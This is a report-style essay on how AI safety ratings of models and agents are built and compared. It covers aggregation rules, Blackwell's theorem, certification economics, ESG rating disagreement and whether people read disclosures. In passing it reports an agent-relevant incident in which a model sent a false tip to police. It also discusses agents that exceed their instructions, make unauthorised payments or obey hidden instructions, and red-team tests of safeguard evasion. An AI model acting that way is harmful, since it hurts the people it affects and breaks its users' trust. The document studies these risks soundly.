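| AI Safety Index | 9 companies | 37 indicators, from public documents and a survey | Average of seven experts' grades | Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, with volunteer experts |
| RiskRubric | Models, with agents planned | Reliability prompts, attacks and developers' documents | Weighted formula, giving 0–100 and A–F | Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, with commercial testing firms |
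| Safety Index | 56 models | Five tests with harmful and harmless requests | Average of refusals and helpful answers, weighted towards refusals | Artificial Analysis, a company |
| AI Security Leaderboard | 4 models with their safeguards | Attempts to get help with serious attacks | Rank by estimated cost to an attacker | FAR.AI, a nonprofit |
| Agent safety ranking | 15 open-weight models with tools | 735 harmful requests, five attempts each | Rank by how often the model complies | Arena, a company |
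| AIRQ | More than 100 agents | Security assessment | Open-source scoring framework | Adversa AI, a security vendor |

Only AIRQ already rates agents, and even a rating of a named agent may not apply under the permissions the invoice firm gives that agent. A rater could address this by grading the agent in a few stated configurations or by testing it inside the firm, though testing inside the firm would cost far more than a public ranking.

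### How far the verdicts agree

Two more model ratings help check whether different raters reach similar verdicts, which would be reassuring. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* grades 17 models from A to D. The *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from F5, a company that sells network security, score models on security and publish a separate score for agents. The table compares three raters' verdicts on four developers.

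| Developer | Future of Life Institute | FAR.AI | EuroSafeAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5: joint first of four | Claude Sonnet 4.6: A, 81 out of 100 |
| OpenAI | C | GPT-5.6 Sol: joint first | GPT-5.5: B, 76 |
| Google | C | Gemini 3.1 Pro: third | Gemini 3.1 Pro: B, 73 |
| xAI | F | Grok 4.5: last | Grok 4.20: B, 71 |

The three raters rank the four developers in the same order, apart from FAR.AI's tie at the top. This is some evidence that the ratings reflect real differences, although four developers are too few to conclude much. But the grades themselves differ widely. One rater fails xAI, while another gives it a B, meaning "Good".

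Most of that difference comes from what the raters examined. The Future of Life Institute's experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure that ties dangerous test results to release decisions. EuroSafeAI tested a model, and a model can behave acceptably in tests even if its developer has neither. The two raters also set different standards. The best company in the Future of Life Institute's index got a C+. EuroSafeAI gave 15 of its 17 models a B, so a buyer who sees only that grade learns very little from it.

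The comparison is cleaner for Google because FAR.AI and EuroSafeAI rated the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found the cost of breaking its safeguards alarmingly low, but EuroSafeAI rated the model good. FAR.AI measured only how well the model resists a determined attacker who wants help with a serious crime. EuroSafeAI averaged three scores, 51, 96 and 71, to get 73. Under its grade boundaries, the 51 alone would have earned a C, but the 96 raised the average. Both ratings could be right, and a hospital worried about biological weapons would sensibly look at a different one from a firm worried about invoices.

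A company's grade can also hide differences between its models. EuroSafeAI gave xAI's Grok 4.20 a B (71 points) and Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent a C (60 points). Almost all of the gap comes from one of the three component scores, which was 96 for Grok 4.20 and 68 for Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent.

Some ratings do put the same companies in opposite orders. F5 gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 65.35, lower than three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which scored between 73 and 78, while the Future of Life Institute placed OpenAI second and Alibaba sixth. These results don't contradict each other, because the institute judged safety policies and F5 judged how secure the models are. FAR.AI's high ranking for OpenAI is harder to reconcile with F5's low score, since both concern security. FAR.AI tested a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its attackers tried to get help with particular crimes. Either difference could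 explain the gap, but a reader can't tell which from the scores.

F5 gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a security score of 98.32 in May 2026, and in July the model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The score may still have been accurate, because it measured security and nobody was attacking the model when it submitted the tip. Anyone who took the score to mean that the model was "safe" would have misunderstood what it measured.

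### Why raters give a verdict

If a rating can mislead in this way, raters need a good reason to issue one. They usually say they want either to put pressure on developers or to save buyers time.

The Future of Life Institute wants to put pressure on AI companies. It argues that competition may reward profits over safety, and that companies will try harder to be safe if the public can see and compare their practices. FAR.AI argues more specifically that everyone's security depends on the weakest model an attacker can reach, because an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try another. A ranking draws attention to the developers at the bottom. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards, which it thinks governments could require when they buy AI systems.

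RiskRubric is mainly for buyers. Sima says security teams face a backlog of models to approve and often end up guessing. The CSA and Noma Security promised a quick assessment that doesn't require deep expertise in AI. Artificial Analysis likewise hopes its index will help people choose a suitable model.

A rating can achieve one of these aims without the other. Mistral's F may embarrass the company into publishing a safety framework, but the invoice firm can't use it to find out whether an agent built on a Mistral model can recognise a forged bill. The firm might learn that from a specialised security score, but such a score could be too obscure to worry any developer.

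The fullest argument for issuing grades predates all six ratings. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a way to grade AI companies' policies for keeping catastrophic risks acceptably low. They thought grading would expose weaknesses and encourage a "race to the top", because many companies want to be seen as responsible. They also thought it would give regulators practice at a job they may have to do one day, and help members of the public, who mostly can't judge these policies themselves and might otherwise believe companies that exaggerate.

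Their rubric has seven criteria, including how likely a policy is to work, how likely the company is to follow it, and whether outsiders scrutinise it. Each criterion gets a letter from A to F. An A means further improvement would be marginal and the effort clearly matches the stakes, while an F means almost every part needs work.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to produce the grades. Outside researchers could fill in a survey, or experts could grade the policies, discuss their reasons and then revise their grades. Alternatively, an auditor with access to confidential documents and key staff could grade them. The survey best protects the graders' independence, while an auditor would see more but would need the company's cooperation. The Future of Life Institute's panel is closest to the survey. Its experts work from public material, including news reports and independent benchmark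 results, and from the companies' answers to the institute's questions.

Most of the later ratings share the rubric's weaknesses. Alaga and colleagues admit that few people may be qualified to grade, and that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively, so different graders may reach different results. Graders may also struggle to tell six levels apart.

Alaga and colleagues' rubric produces what this report calls a profile, and they did not propose an overall grade. One of their made-up policies gets an A for transparency and a D for credibility, meaning that outsiders can easily understand it but have little reason to think it would work. They doubted that all seven criteria matter equally but did not assign weights. Anyone who wanted a single grade for that policy would have to decide how much the A should make up for the D.

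## What is lost and gained when many measurements become one grade

A rater needs a rule to combine an A for transparency and a D for credibility into one grade. The three common rules can give the same agent very different grades.

### Averages, weakest links and pass marks

Suppose an agent has scores s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, …, s<sub>n</sub> on n qualities, each from 0 to 100. A weighted average multiplies each score by a weight for its importance and adds up the results:

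S = w<sub>1</sub>s<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>s<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>s<sub>n</sub>, where the weights add up to 1.

Under this rule, a good score on one quality makes up for a bad one on another. If privacy and reliability have equal weights, ten extra points for reliability cancel out ten lost points for privacy, even if no user would accept that trade.

The weakest-link rule takes the lowest score and ignores the rest:

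S = min(s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, …, s<sub>n</sub>).

Using the lowest score as the grade makes sense if one serious weakness is enough to cause harm, because politeness doesn't make an agent that leaks bank details any safer. But testing another quality can lower the grade but never raise it, so a developer whose agent goes through more tests will tend to look worse. Every score also has some measurement error, so the lowest of many scores is often low partly by chance.

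A rater can set a pass mark t<sub>i</sub> for each quality, so that an agent passes if s<sub>i</sub> ≥ t<sub>i</sub> for every i and fails otherwise. A rater can instead set one pass mark for the weighted average, S ≥ t, which again lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Either way, readers can't tell an agent that barely passed from one that passed easily.

### One pair of agents, two winners

RiskRubric, the Cloud Security Alliance's rating, uses a weighted average. Catteddu gives both the original weights and those planned for the new version. The two agents in the table are invented. A high score for Excessive Agency means the agent stays within its task.

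| Pillar | Old weight | New weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 15% | 16% | 90 | 82 |
| Reliability | 20% | 16% | 90 | 82 |
| Security | 25% | 20% | 90 | 82 |
| Privacy | 20% | 16% | 90 | 82 |
| Safety | 15% | 16% | 90 | 82 |
| Reputation | 5% | 0% | 90 | 82 |
| Excessive Agency | 0% | 16% | 30 | 82 |

With the old weights, Agent A scores 90 and Agent B scores 82. With the new weights, Agent A falls to 0.84 × 90 + 0.16 × 30 = 80.4 and Agent B stays at 82, so Agent B now leads even though neither agent has changed. The two would tie if Excessive Agency counted for 13.3% of the score instead of 16%, and Agent A would lead at any lower weight.

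Agent A does worse under the weakest-link rule, which gives it 30, and it fails any test that requires at least 70 on every pillar. But if the rater requires only an average of 80, both agents pass, and a buyer can't tell from the certificates that one of them often exceeds its instructions.

The email user may still be right to choose Agent A. If her agent can only write drafts, it can't do much damage by overstepping, and she benefits every day from Agent A's better privacy and security. She might give Excessive Agency a weight of 5% and divide the rest among the other pillars, which puts Agent A ahead by 87 to 82. If the agent could send mail on its own, she should probably reconsider.

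If the firm's invoice agent oversteps, it could make a payment that nobody authorised. If the firm gives Excessive Agency a weight of 40%, Agent B wins by 82 to 66.

Catteddu says the new RiskRubric will also adjust its scoring to the type of service, because models, agents and tool servers carry different risks. That is sensible, but the email user and the firm are both choosing an agent, so the same weights would apply to both, and no single set of weights can rank Agent A first for her and Agent B first for the firm. RiskRubric reports a result for each pillar, so either of them could recalculate the grade with their own weights in a few minutes.

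### Z.ai, Alibaba and the missing fractions

Readers can't always recalculate an overall score, even if the rater publishes its components. The Future of Life Institute gives each company a letter grade in six domains and an overall score to two decimal places. In the July 2026 ratings, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have the same grades in five domains, and Alibaba has a better grade in the sixth.

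| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F (0) | F (0) |
| Current harms | C- (1.7) | C- (1.7) |
| Safety frameworks | D- (0.7) | D- (0.7) |
| Existential safety | F (0) | F (0) |
| Governance and accountability | F (0) | D- (0.7) |
| Information sharing | D (1.0) | D (1.0) |
| Average of the letters | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Published overall score | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Alibaba has the better letter grades, but the institute scores Z.ai a hundredth of a point higher. That lead is too small to mean anything in itself, and both companies get a D- overall. The gap between the last two rows is more interesting.

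The explanation is probably rounding rather than hidden weights for the six domains. The Future of Life Institute says that the overall score is a plain average of the domain scores, but it seems to round scores down when it converts them to letters. It gives xAI an F for an overall score of 0.65, although 0.65 is much closer to a D- (0.7) than to an F (0). If it treats domains the same way, an F can stand for anything from 0 to just under 0.7. Z.ai has three Fs and Alibaba has two, so more of Z.ai's score can be lost in the letters. Publishing the domain scores as decimals would solve this problem with almost no extra work.

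Readers can't recover the weights that experts gave to the indicators within each domain, and not every expert graded every domain. Even a plain average across domains can give indicators unequal weight, because some domains have more indicators than others. Existential safety has four and information sharing has ten. If an expert treats the indicators within a domain alike, each one on existential safety counts for 1/24 of the overall score and each one on information sharing for only 1/60.

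The experts' freedom has some advantages over a fixed formula. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy looks reasonable on paper, but the institute says Meta undermines it by enforcing an agreement that stops people from criticising the company. Under a formula, Meta would probably get credit for the policy and perhaps lose points elsewhere, but an expert can decide that the policy is worth very little if people are afraid to use it.

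### Blackwell's theorem

A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951 supports giving readers the findings themselves. It concerns when one source of information is better than another for every possible decision, and it implies that a rating computed from a disclosure about an AI agent can't help an ideal reader more than the disclosure does.

Let θ stand for how the agent will really behave, which the reader doesn't know. Let X be the disclosure and Y = g(X) a rating that someone calculates from it. The reader chooses an action a, such as signing up or walking away, and gets a payoff u(a, θ). *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) defines the value of a source of information as the payoff the reader can expect if they take the best action after each thing they might learn from it:

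V(X) = E[ max<sub>a</sub> E[ u(a, θ) | X ] ].

The theorem then implies that V(Y) ≤ V(X), whatever the reader believed beforehand and whatever they care about. Someone who has the disclosure can always calculate the rating and act on that alone, so having the disclosure can't leave them worse off than having only the rating.

For example, suppose Agent A's unauthorised payments would cost the firm $10,000 a year and Agent B's would cost it $1,000. If a rater gives both agents the same grade, the firm has to pick at random and would lose $5,500 a year on average. With the disclosure it would pick Agent B and lose $1,000, so the disclosure is worth $4,500 a year more than the grade. The email user could use the same disclosure to pick Agent A.

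*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies the theorem to the explanations that some AI systems give for their predictions. If software derives an explanation entirely from the data and the prediction, an ideal user who already has both gains nothing from it. Real users often find explanations helpful because they are not ideal users. Ratings may likewise help real users, even those who already have the underlying measurements.

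Blackwell's full result also covers ratings that add random noise. Y is a "garbling" of X if someone could produce it from X without taking another look at the agent. In symbols, there must be probabilities K(y | x), which don't depend on θ, such that

P(y | θ) = Σ<sub>x</sub> K(y | x) P(x | θ).

*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three equivalent conditions: Y is a garbling of X, any strategy a reader can follow with Y is also available with X, and every ideal reader likes X at least as much as Y.

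Because the conditions are equivalent, the theorem also shows when a rating can be better. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) prove that if Y is not a garbling of X, there is at least one decision for which someone would do better with Y. So the theorem doesn't count against a rater who has seen things the public has not. An auditor who reads confidential documents and interviews staff can issue a letter grade that contains new information, and so can a company that runs its own tests. Such a rater could still publish the findings alongside the grade, which for an ideal reader would be at least as good as the grade alone.

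### What the theorem takes for granted

An ideal reader reads without effort, but a real reader has limited time and attention. If the extra effort of reading the disclosure rather than the rating is equivalent to a loss of r, the disclosure is worth reading only if V(X) − V(Y) is greater than r. The firm can save $4,500 a year by spending an afternoon on the details. The email user might gain only a few dollars' worth of convenience, so she could reasonably stop at the grade even if she understood every line of the disclosure.

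An ideal reader interprets the findings correctly and then takes the best action. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that better information can leave people worse off if they follow some other rule.

For example, suppose the email user loses 10 points if she uses an unsafe agent and 2 points if she goes without a safe one. She should use an agent only if the chance that it is unsafe is below one in six, but she uses any agent that she thinks is more likely safe than not. At first she thinks a certain agent has a 60% chance of being unsafe, so she avoids it, and her expected loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 points.

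She then reads an accurate disclosure, which is equally likely to move her estimate to 40% or to 80%. At 80% she still avoids the agent and expects to lose 0.4 points. At 40% she starts using it and expects to lose 4. Reading the disclosure therefore raises her average loss from 0.8 to 2.2 points. An ideal reader would have avoided the agent in both cases, so reading would not have raised their average loss.

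A rating can protect such a reader if the rater sets the threshold well, but it can't protect everyone at once because the right threshold depends on what each person stands to lose.

The theorem also assumes that the choice between two reports on the same tests of the same agent won't affect which agents developers submit for testing or how they build them. Economists who study certification have mostly focused on cases where the choice does affect these decisions.

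### How a coarse grade can tell buyers more

Many certifiers measure quality precisely but publish only a pass. The Energy Star label, for instance, confirms that a product meets a standard for low energy use but doesn't show how much energy it uses. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) argue in *Coarse Grades* that publishing only a pass can leave the public better informed, because more sellers will agree to be graded.

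In their model, each seller knows the quality of its own product, which ranges from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, every level is equally likely. Applying for a certificate takes time and trouble that a seller values at c. Buyers pay what they think the product is worth, so a seller applies only if the certificate raises buyers' estimate by at least c. The certifier tries to minimize the average squared error of buyers' estimates.

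Suppose the certifier publishes exact scores and every seller with quality above some level x applies. Buyers assume that an uncertified product has the average quality of those below x, which is x/2. A seller exactly at x gains x − x/2 from its certificate and pays c, so it breaks even when x = 2c. If c is 0.4, only sellers above 0.8 apply, and buyers can't tell the other 80% apart.

Now suppose the certifier says only whether quality is above 0.5. Buyers value a certified product at 0.75 and an uncertified one at 0.25, so the certificate is worth 0.5. This is more than it costs, so every seller above 0.5 applies. A seller at 0.55 who would not pay for a score of 0.55 will pay for a pass. The table gives the results for c = 0.4, including a third scheme that Harbaugh and Rasmusen call "honors" grading.

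| What the certifier publishes | Who applies | Buyers' average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | 0.083 |
| Exact scores | Top 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass or no pass, with the pass mark at 0.5 | Top 50% | 0.021 |
| A pass from 0.4 to 0.8, exact scores above that | Top 60% | 0.011 |

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that in their model the best scheme is always pass-fail or honors grading, never exact scores. But if sellers start with different reputations, several letter grades can be best, because a well-known seller may want only the top grade while an unknown one would welcome a lower one.

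This is consistent with Blackwell. A pass is less informative than an exact score for the same seller, but most of these sellers would have had no score if exact scores had been reported.

The best scheme depends heavily on c, the cost of certification. A cost of 0.4 is 40% of the difference in price between the best and the worst product, which seems high for a test of an AI agent. In the simple version of the model, pass-fail beats exact scores only if c is above about 0.31. When certification is cheap, the best scheme gives nearly everyone an exact score and a plain pass only to a small group near the bottom.

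The argument also works only if sellers can refuse to be graded. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found data on 174 voluntary environmental labels, of which only five gave exact scores or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. This fits the theory, but five mandatory labels is a small sample, and voluntary labels may be simple for other reasons.

Most current AI ratings don't depend on a developer's consent. Arena can download open-weight models and test them, and the Future of Life Institute grades companies that ignore its survey. These raters have no reason to make their results less precise to attract developers. Auditors of finished agents have more reason to do so, because they need access to confidential records and the developer's staff. A developer with a decent but unimpressive agent might agree to a pass-fail audit and refuse one that would publish a score of 61.

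Even then, the model assumes that developers know how good their agents are before they apply, and some don't. A developer that is unsure whether its agent will pass may avoid any public test, and the certifier would have to decide whether to announce failures.

### The certifier that passes nearly everyone

Harbaugh and Rasmusen consider a certifier that wants the public to be well informed. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies one that wants to make money. It finds that a certifier with no competitors may make the most money by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen summarise as passing everyone except the very worst.

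The same invented market shows why this pays for the certifier. If almost every seller passes, buyers value a certified product at about 0.5, the overall average. But they assume that a product without a certificate is one of the few terrible ones, worth about 0. Each seller will therefore pay up to roughly 0.5 for a certificate. The certifier collects a large fee from nearly everyone, while buyers learn almost nothing.

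A buyer should want to know how many agents fail a certification before being impressed by one that passed.

Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. In the later paper *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, a monopoly certifier also gives noisy signals, but sellers decide how good to make their products, and how much the certifier reveals strongly affects that decision. So a rating scheme can change how safe agents are as well as what buyers know about them. Blackwell's theorem doesn't account for the effect on safety.

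Vagueness can also have an honest purpose. Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, argue that less precise reports limit the bribes a seller could offer, presumably because a better report is worth less if buyers know it is imprecise. In their model, a certifier that cares enough about its future business can publish everything and stay honest, while one that cares somewhat less stays honest only if its reports are vaguer.

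These models reach different conclusions about how much a certifier should reveal because they assume different aims for the certifier and different choices for sellers. In all of them, a coarse grade needs a reason. A rater that already has the detailed results, and could test agents without anyone's permission, would need a reason other than those in the models to publish only a letter, such as its readers' limited time.

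### Why raters disagree

Even if a rating is just a formula applied to findings, publishing the formula may not be enough to explain why two raters disagree. The best evidence on this comes from ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct, which resemble AI safety ratings because they combine many different qualities into one verdict.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the 2014 ratings that six leading ESG raters gave the same 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. At 0.54, one rating accounts for only about 29% of the variation in another. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of 0.99.

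The researchers then separated three sources of disagreement. Raters may cover different topics, for example if only one considers lobbying. They may measure the same topic differently, as when one uses staff turnover to judge how a company treats its workers and another uses the number of lawsuits. Or they may give the same topic different weights.

To separate the sources of disagreement, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories. They averaged each rater's indicators within a category and estimated the weights that best reproduced its overall ratings. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, the choice of topics for 38% and weights for only 6%.

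Exactly how much of the raters' disagreement comes from their choice of topics, and how much from measurement, depends on how one sorts the indicators. If Berg and colleagues had matched only identical indicators, the raters would have had nothing in common, and the study would have attributed all the disagreement to the choice of topics. But the results were consistent with a different set of categories and with data from 2017.

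Part of the measurement problem was a halo effect. A rater that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in the others, beyond what the company's identity and the category would explain. This effect accounted for 15% of the variation in category scores. An AI rating could have the same problem if it relies on experts who know which company they are grading. An automated test is less exposed to it, though its designers still choose what counts as a failure.

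Publishing the weights behind ESG ratings would address only a small part of the disagreement among raters. Most of it would remain even if all six raters used identical weights, and Berg and colleagues conclude that "adjusting weights will achieve little".

The weights decided the comparison between Agents A and B because Agent A's scores are unusually uneven and the two agents' totals are close, which is when weights matter most. The 6% measures how far raters' weights differ from one another, but a buyer cares about how far those weights differ from its own. Six raters could agree on weights that are wrong for the invoice firm. The firm still benefits from seeing the weights and the separate scores, but it shouldn't expect them to explain why two raters rank its agents differently.

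AI safety ratings probably have much the same problem as ESG ratings, which is that the quality they rate is not clearly defined. Credit raters try to predict whether a borrower will default, but trustworthiness has no such event to predict. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and found that researchers still contest the concept itself. Narrower qualities are easier to define. For example, raters can agree on what it means for an agent to obey a hidden instruction even if they disagree about whether the agent is trustworthy.

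Raters who publish their weights still have to choose how to count. Arena's average for harmful requests nearly doubled when any success in five attempts counted, instead of each attempt being counted separately. Two raters could publish identical weights, count the same runs in these two ways, and leave buyers with very different impressions.

One response would be to make every rater use the same method. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this for ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure, make that measure easier for companies to manipulate and discourage research on better ones. They think existing ratings contain a real signal despite the noise. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon see more promise in harmonising what companies disclose, so that raters at least start from the same data. Progress has been slow, and *Toward Trustworthy Evaluation of Sustainability Rating Methodologies*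 (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says ratings of the same company still vary widely.

Raters of AI agents have a big advantage over raters of companies because they can run the same model again with a different way of counting. Nobody can rerun a company's year to find out whether turnover or lawsuits better reflect how it treated its workers. If F5 and FAR.AI published their attacks, settings and definitions of success, someone could find out why OpenAI's models do well with one and poorly with the other. But publishing the attacks would also help attackers and let developers train on them, so an independent laboratory with private access to both sets of tests might have to do the comparison.

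## Why people often do not read or use disclosures

Blackwell's theorem assumes that the reader has taken in the whole disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue that people seldom do this, so laws that require disclosure can't reliably improve their decisions. They searched the statutes of three American states, found several hundred that require disclosure, and reviewed the research on whether such rules work.

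Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize laws that make a lender, doctor or shop give a standard package of information to someone facing an unfamiliar choice. They don't deny that information can help people decide, but the package works only if people read it, understand it and have time for it alongside all the other disclosures they receive. They think these conditions are rarely met together. They also doubt that people want to make every important decision by gathering all the facts and weighing them.

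### Few people open the document

Few people who shop for software online read the licence agreement, although it is easy to reach. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. A 2009 version of the study, covering 66 companies, found about the same rate even though it counted anyone who had the page open for one second.

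The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms*, a report on trials for the British government, cites opening rates for terms and privacy policies that range from under 1% to roughly 20%, depending on the setting. Evidence from medicine suggests that people may overlook safety reports too, even if they care more about them than about licences. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a survey in which fewer than 1% of patients knew the rating of their hospital or surgeon, although people widely think that quality of care matters most when they choose a health plan. This counts against ratings as well as disclosures, since even a single grade can't help patients who haven't seen it.

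### Clear writing does not guarantee understanding

Many people who open a disclosure will struggle with the numbers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe a test that asked women of above-average literacy three questions, including what 1% of 1,000 is. Thirty per cent got none right and 16% got all three. An entry such as "the agent obeyed 4% of hidden instructions" would mean little to many of them.

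Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that simplifying disclosures, the usual remedy, has had little success despite decades of effort by experts, because a text without technical words needs many more plain ones and becomes too long to read.

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested this with a survey on risky sexual behaviour, a subject people have good reason to keep private. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, each respondent saw one of six versions of the same privacy notice. One version followed all the recommended practices for clear writing and layout, one followed none, and the others followed some. A control group saw a blank screen. The notice warned that the researchers would sell the answers and give them to insurance companies.

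The simpler versions had "little or no effect" on how well people understood the notice, what they thought their rights were, or how much they revealed. People who saw these versions were content with the policy, but so was the group that had seen a blank screen. Ben-Shahar had a stake in this result. He had written, in a summary of his book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". But he and Chilton circulated a draft with their predictions before they collected the data.

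The experiment does not show whether people skipped the notice or read it and ignored it. Another study from the same conference suggests that reading may not be enough. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 Americans either vague or explicit extracts from Google's and Facebook's privacy policies. Evidence suggested that the participants read the extracts closely, but the wording did not measurably change what they thought they had agreed to. Strahilevitz thinks people rely instead on their experience of what companies do. The email user may likewise assume that an agent from a famous company must be careful with her mail, even after reading a disclosure that contradicts this.

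*How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2011) tested a two- to four-page summary that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was proposing as an alternative to the full prospectus, which can run to hundreds of pages. The researchers asked 186 Harvard staff to invest one imaginary $100,000 portfolio in stock funds and another in bond funds. Participants had money at stake, since each later received 0.1% of the final value of one portfolio, or about $100. One group received the full prospectuses, another received the summaries, and a third received the summaries and could ask for the full versions, though only a few did.

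The summaries saved time but did not change what people chose. In all three groups, people largely ignored the charges for buying and selling. Participants whose investment would last only a month chose funds whose charges averaged two percentage points more than those of the cheapest selection. To justify this, they would have had to expect their funds to return 24 percentage points a year more than the cheapest selection.

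The experiment may understate how carefully people read when they have savings at risk, because this apparently serious mistake amounted to only $2, or 2% of $100. Beshears and colleagues also mention a study in which people responded more to past performance when given a much briefer summary that compared each fund with similar funds. That study used fictional funds and asked only what people intended to do, but it suggests that a comparison may help more than a shorter version of the same text.

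### Each disclosure competes with all the others

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think their strongest argument is that there are too many disclosures, even if each might be worth reading for someone with nothing else to do. They imagine a man called Chris Consumer who reads every disclosure he meets in a day, from the warning on his toaster cord to the terms of a news website. That evening he falls asleep over the papers for refinancing his house, probably the one decision that deserved his attention.

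McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long Americans would have needed in 2008 to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. The typical policy among the 75 popular websites they measured had about 2,500 words, or ten minutes' reading. They estimated that an average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. They valued that time at $3,534 per person and $781 billion for the country.

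The dollar figures depend heavily on the value placed on time. McDonald and Cranor valued an hour at work at twice the average wage and an hour at home at a quarter of it, so nearly 80% of the cost comes from the minority of sites that people first visit at work. The estimates of hours are more robust, though they may be too low for people who want to compare several sites before choosing one.

The email user will encounter fewer than 1,462 agents, but a system card takes hours rather than minutes to read. She would need to read at least two to compare agents, and each new model comes with another card.

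### When reading is worth the time

Not reading can be a sensible choice. Let p be the chance that a disclosure will change the reader's decision, G the average gain if it does, and c the cost of reading. The reader should go ahead if

p × G > c.

Suppose a 150-page system card would take the email user five hours to read and she values her time at $60 an hour, so c is $300. She thinks there is a 5% chance that reading it would lead her to pick a different agent, which would be worth $1,000 to her. The expected gain is 0.05 × $1,000 = $50, so she should not read the card. She would need a 30% chance of changing her mind to break even. Even if she valued her free time at $15 an hour, reading would cost $75, which is still more than the expected gain.

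For the firm with the invoice agent, avoiding a bad choice might be worth $500,000. With the same 5% chance that reading the card changes the decision, the expected gain is $25,000, so the firm should have someone read it even if that takes two weeks and costs $10,000. If reading it took five hours and cost $300 in total, a 0.06% chance of changing the decision would justify the expense.

The software shoppers' behaviour roughly fits this formula. They were more likely to open the licence of a small company, or of a slightly suspicious product such as free software, where they had more reason to expect a nasty surprise.

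But people have to guess p and G before they read. If the email user has never heard of hidden instructions, she will think the card almost certainly won't change her mind, and she may be badly wrong. She may also leave out other people's losses, such as those of friends who would be harmed if the agent leaked their letters and who had no say in whether she read the card.

Lowering the cost of reading is easier than raising the gain. If she could find the answers to her questions about permissions, storage and hidden instructions on one page in five minutes, c would fall to $5, and even a 0.5% chance of changing her decision would make reading worthwhile. A grade would take a few seconds to read, and software that reads the full card for her might lower the cost nearly as much.

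### When disclosure does work

Critics of Ben-Shahar and Schneider acknowledge many of these failures but reject the general conclusion. *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach by ignoring the many situations where mandatory disclosure seems to work.

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined 18 disclosure policies in the United States and elsewhere to see why some succeed and others fail. They acknowledge that such policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive, because the information is incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people who receive it. But they think a policy can succeed if the information is accurate, the rules stay ahead of companies looking for loopholes, and, above all, the policy is designed around what ordinary people need.

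The Transparency Policy Project, which the three of them run, describes success as a cycle in which people change their behavior in response to new facts, and companies then change theirs to win those people back. This only works if the facts become part of an everyday decision. Most people won't search a government database before eating out, but they may notice a hygiene grade on a restaurant's door. *Fudging the Nudge* calls restaurant grading the "poster child" of this approach. But a letter grade is a summary rating, so the example is better evidence for delivering information at the right moment than for reporting findings item by item.

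An agent could also present findings when the user is deciding whether to grant it access. When the email user connects her inbox, the permission screen could show that the agent can send messages without asking, and how often it obeyed hidden instructions in tests. She would see both facts while she could still refuse access, whereas she would never open a long document to find them on page 90.

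Disclosures are hard to make accurate. American colleges must publish annual crime statistics. Ben-Shahar and Schneider point out that a college that encourages students to report crimes will look more dangerous than one that doesn't. The reports also give totals rather than rates, so a large college looks worse than a small one. A list of known incidents would be just as unfair to a developer that monitors its agents closely. It would help if developers also published how many tasks the agent had done and how they looked for problems.

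Better presentation also seems to have more effect than the Chicago experiment suggests. A Behavioural Insights Team guide for businesses (2019), based on tests of ways to present online terms, reports that some techniques make a real difference to how many people open the terms and how well they understand them. The results may differ partly because these techniques aim to get the main points across to people who won't read the full text, whereas Ben-Shahar and Chilton mostly varied how well a complete notice was written. The guide is also about engagement and understanding, and people can understand a term without acting on it.

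### One line or a paragraph?

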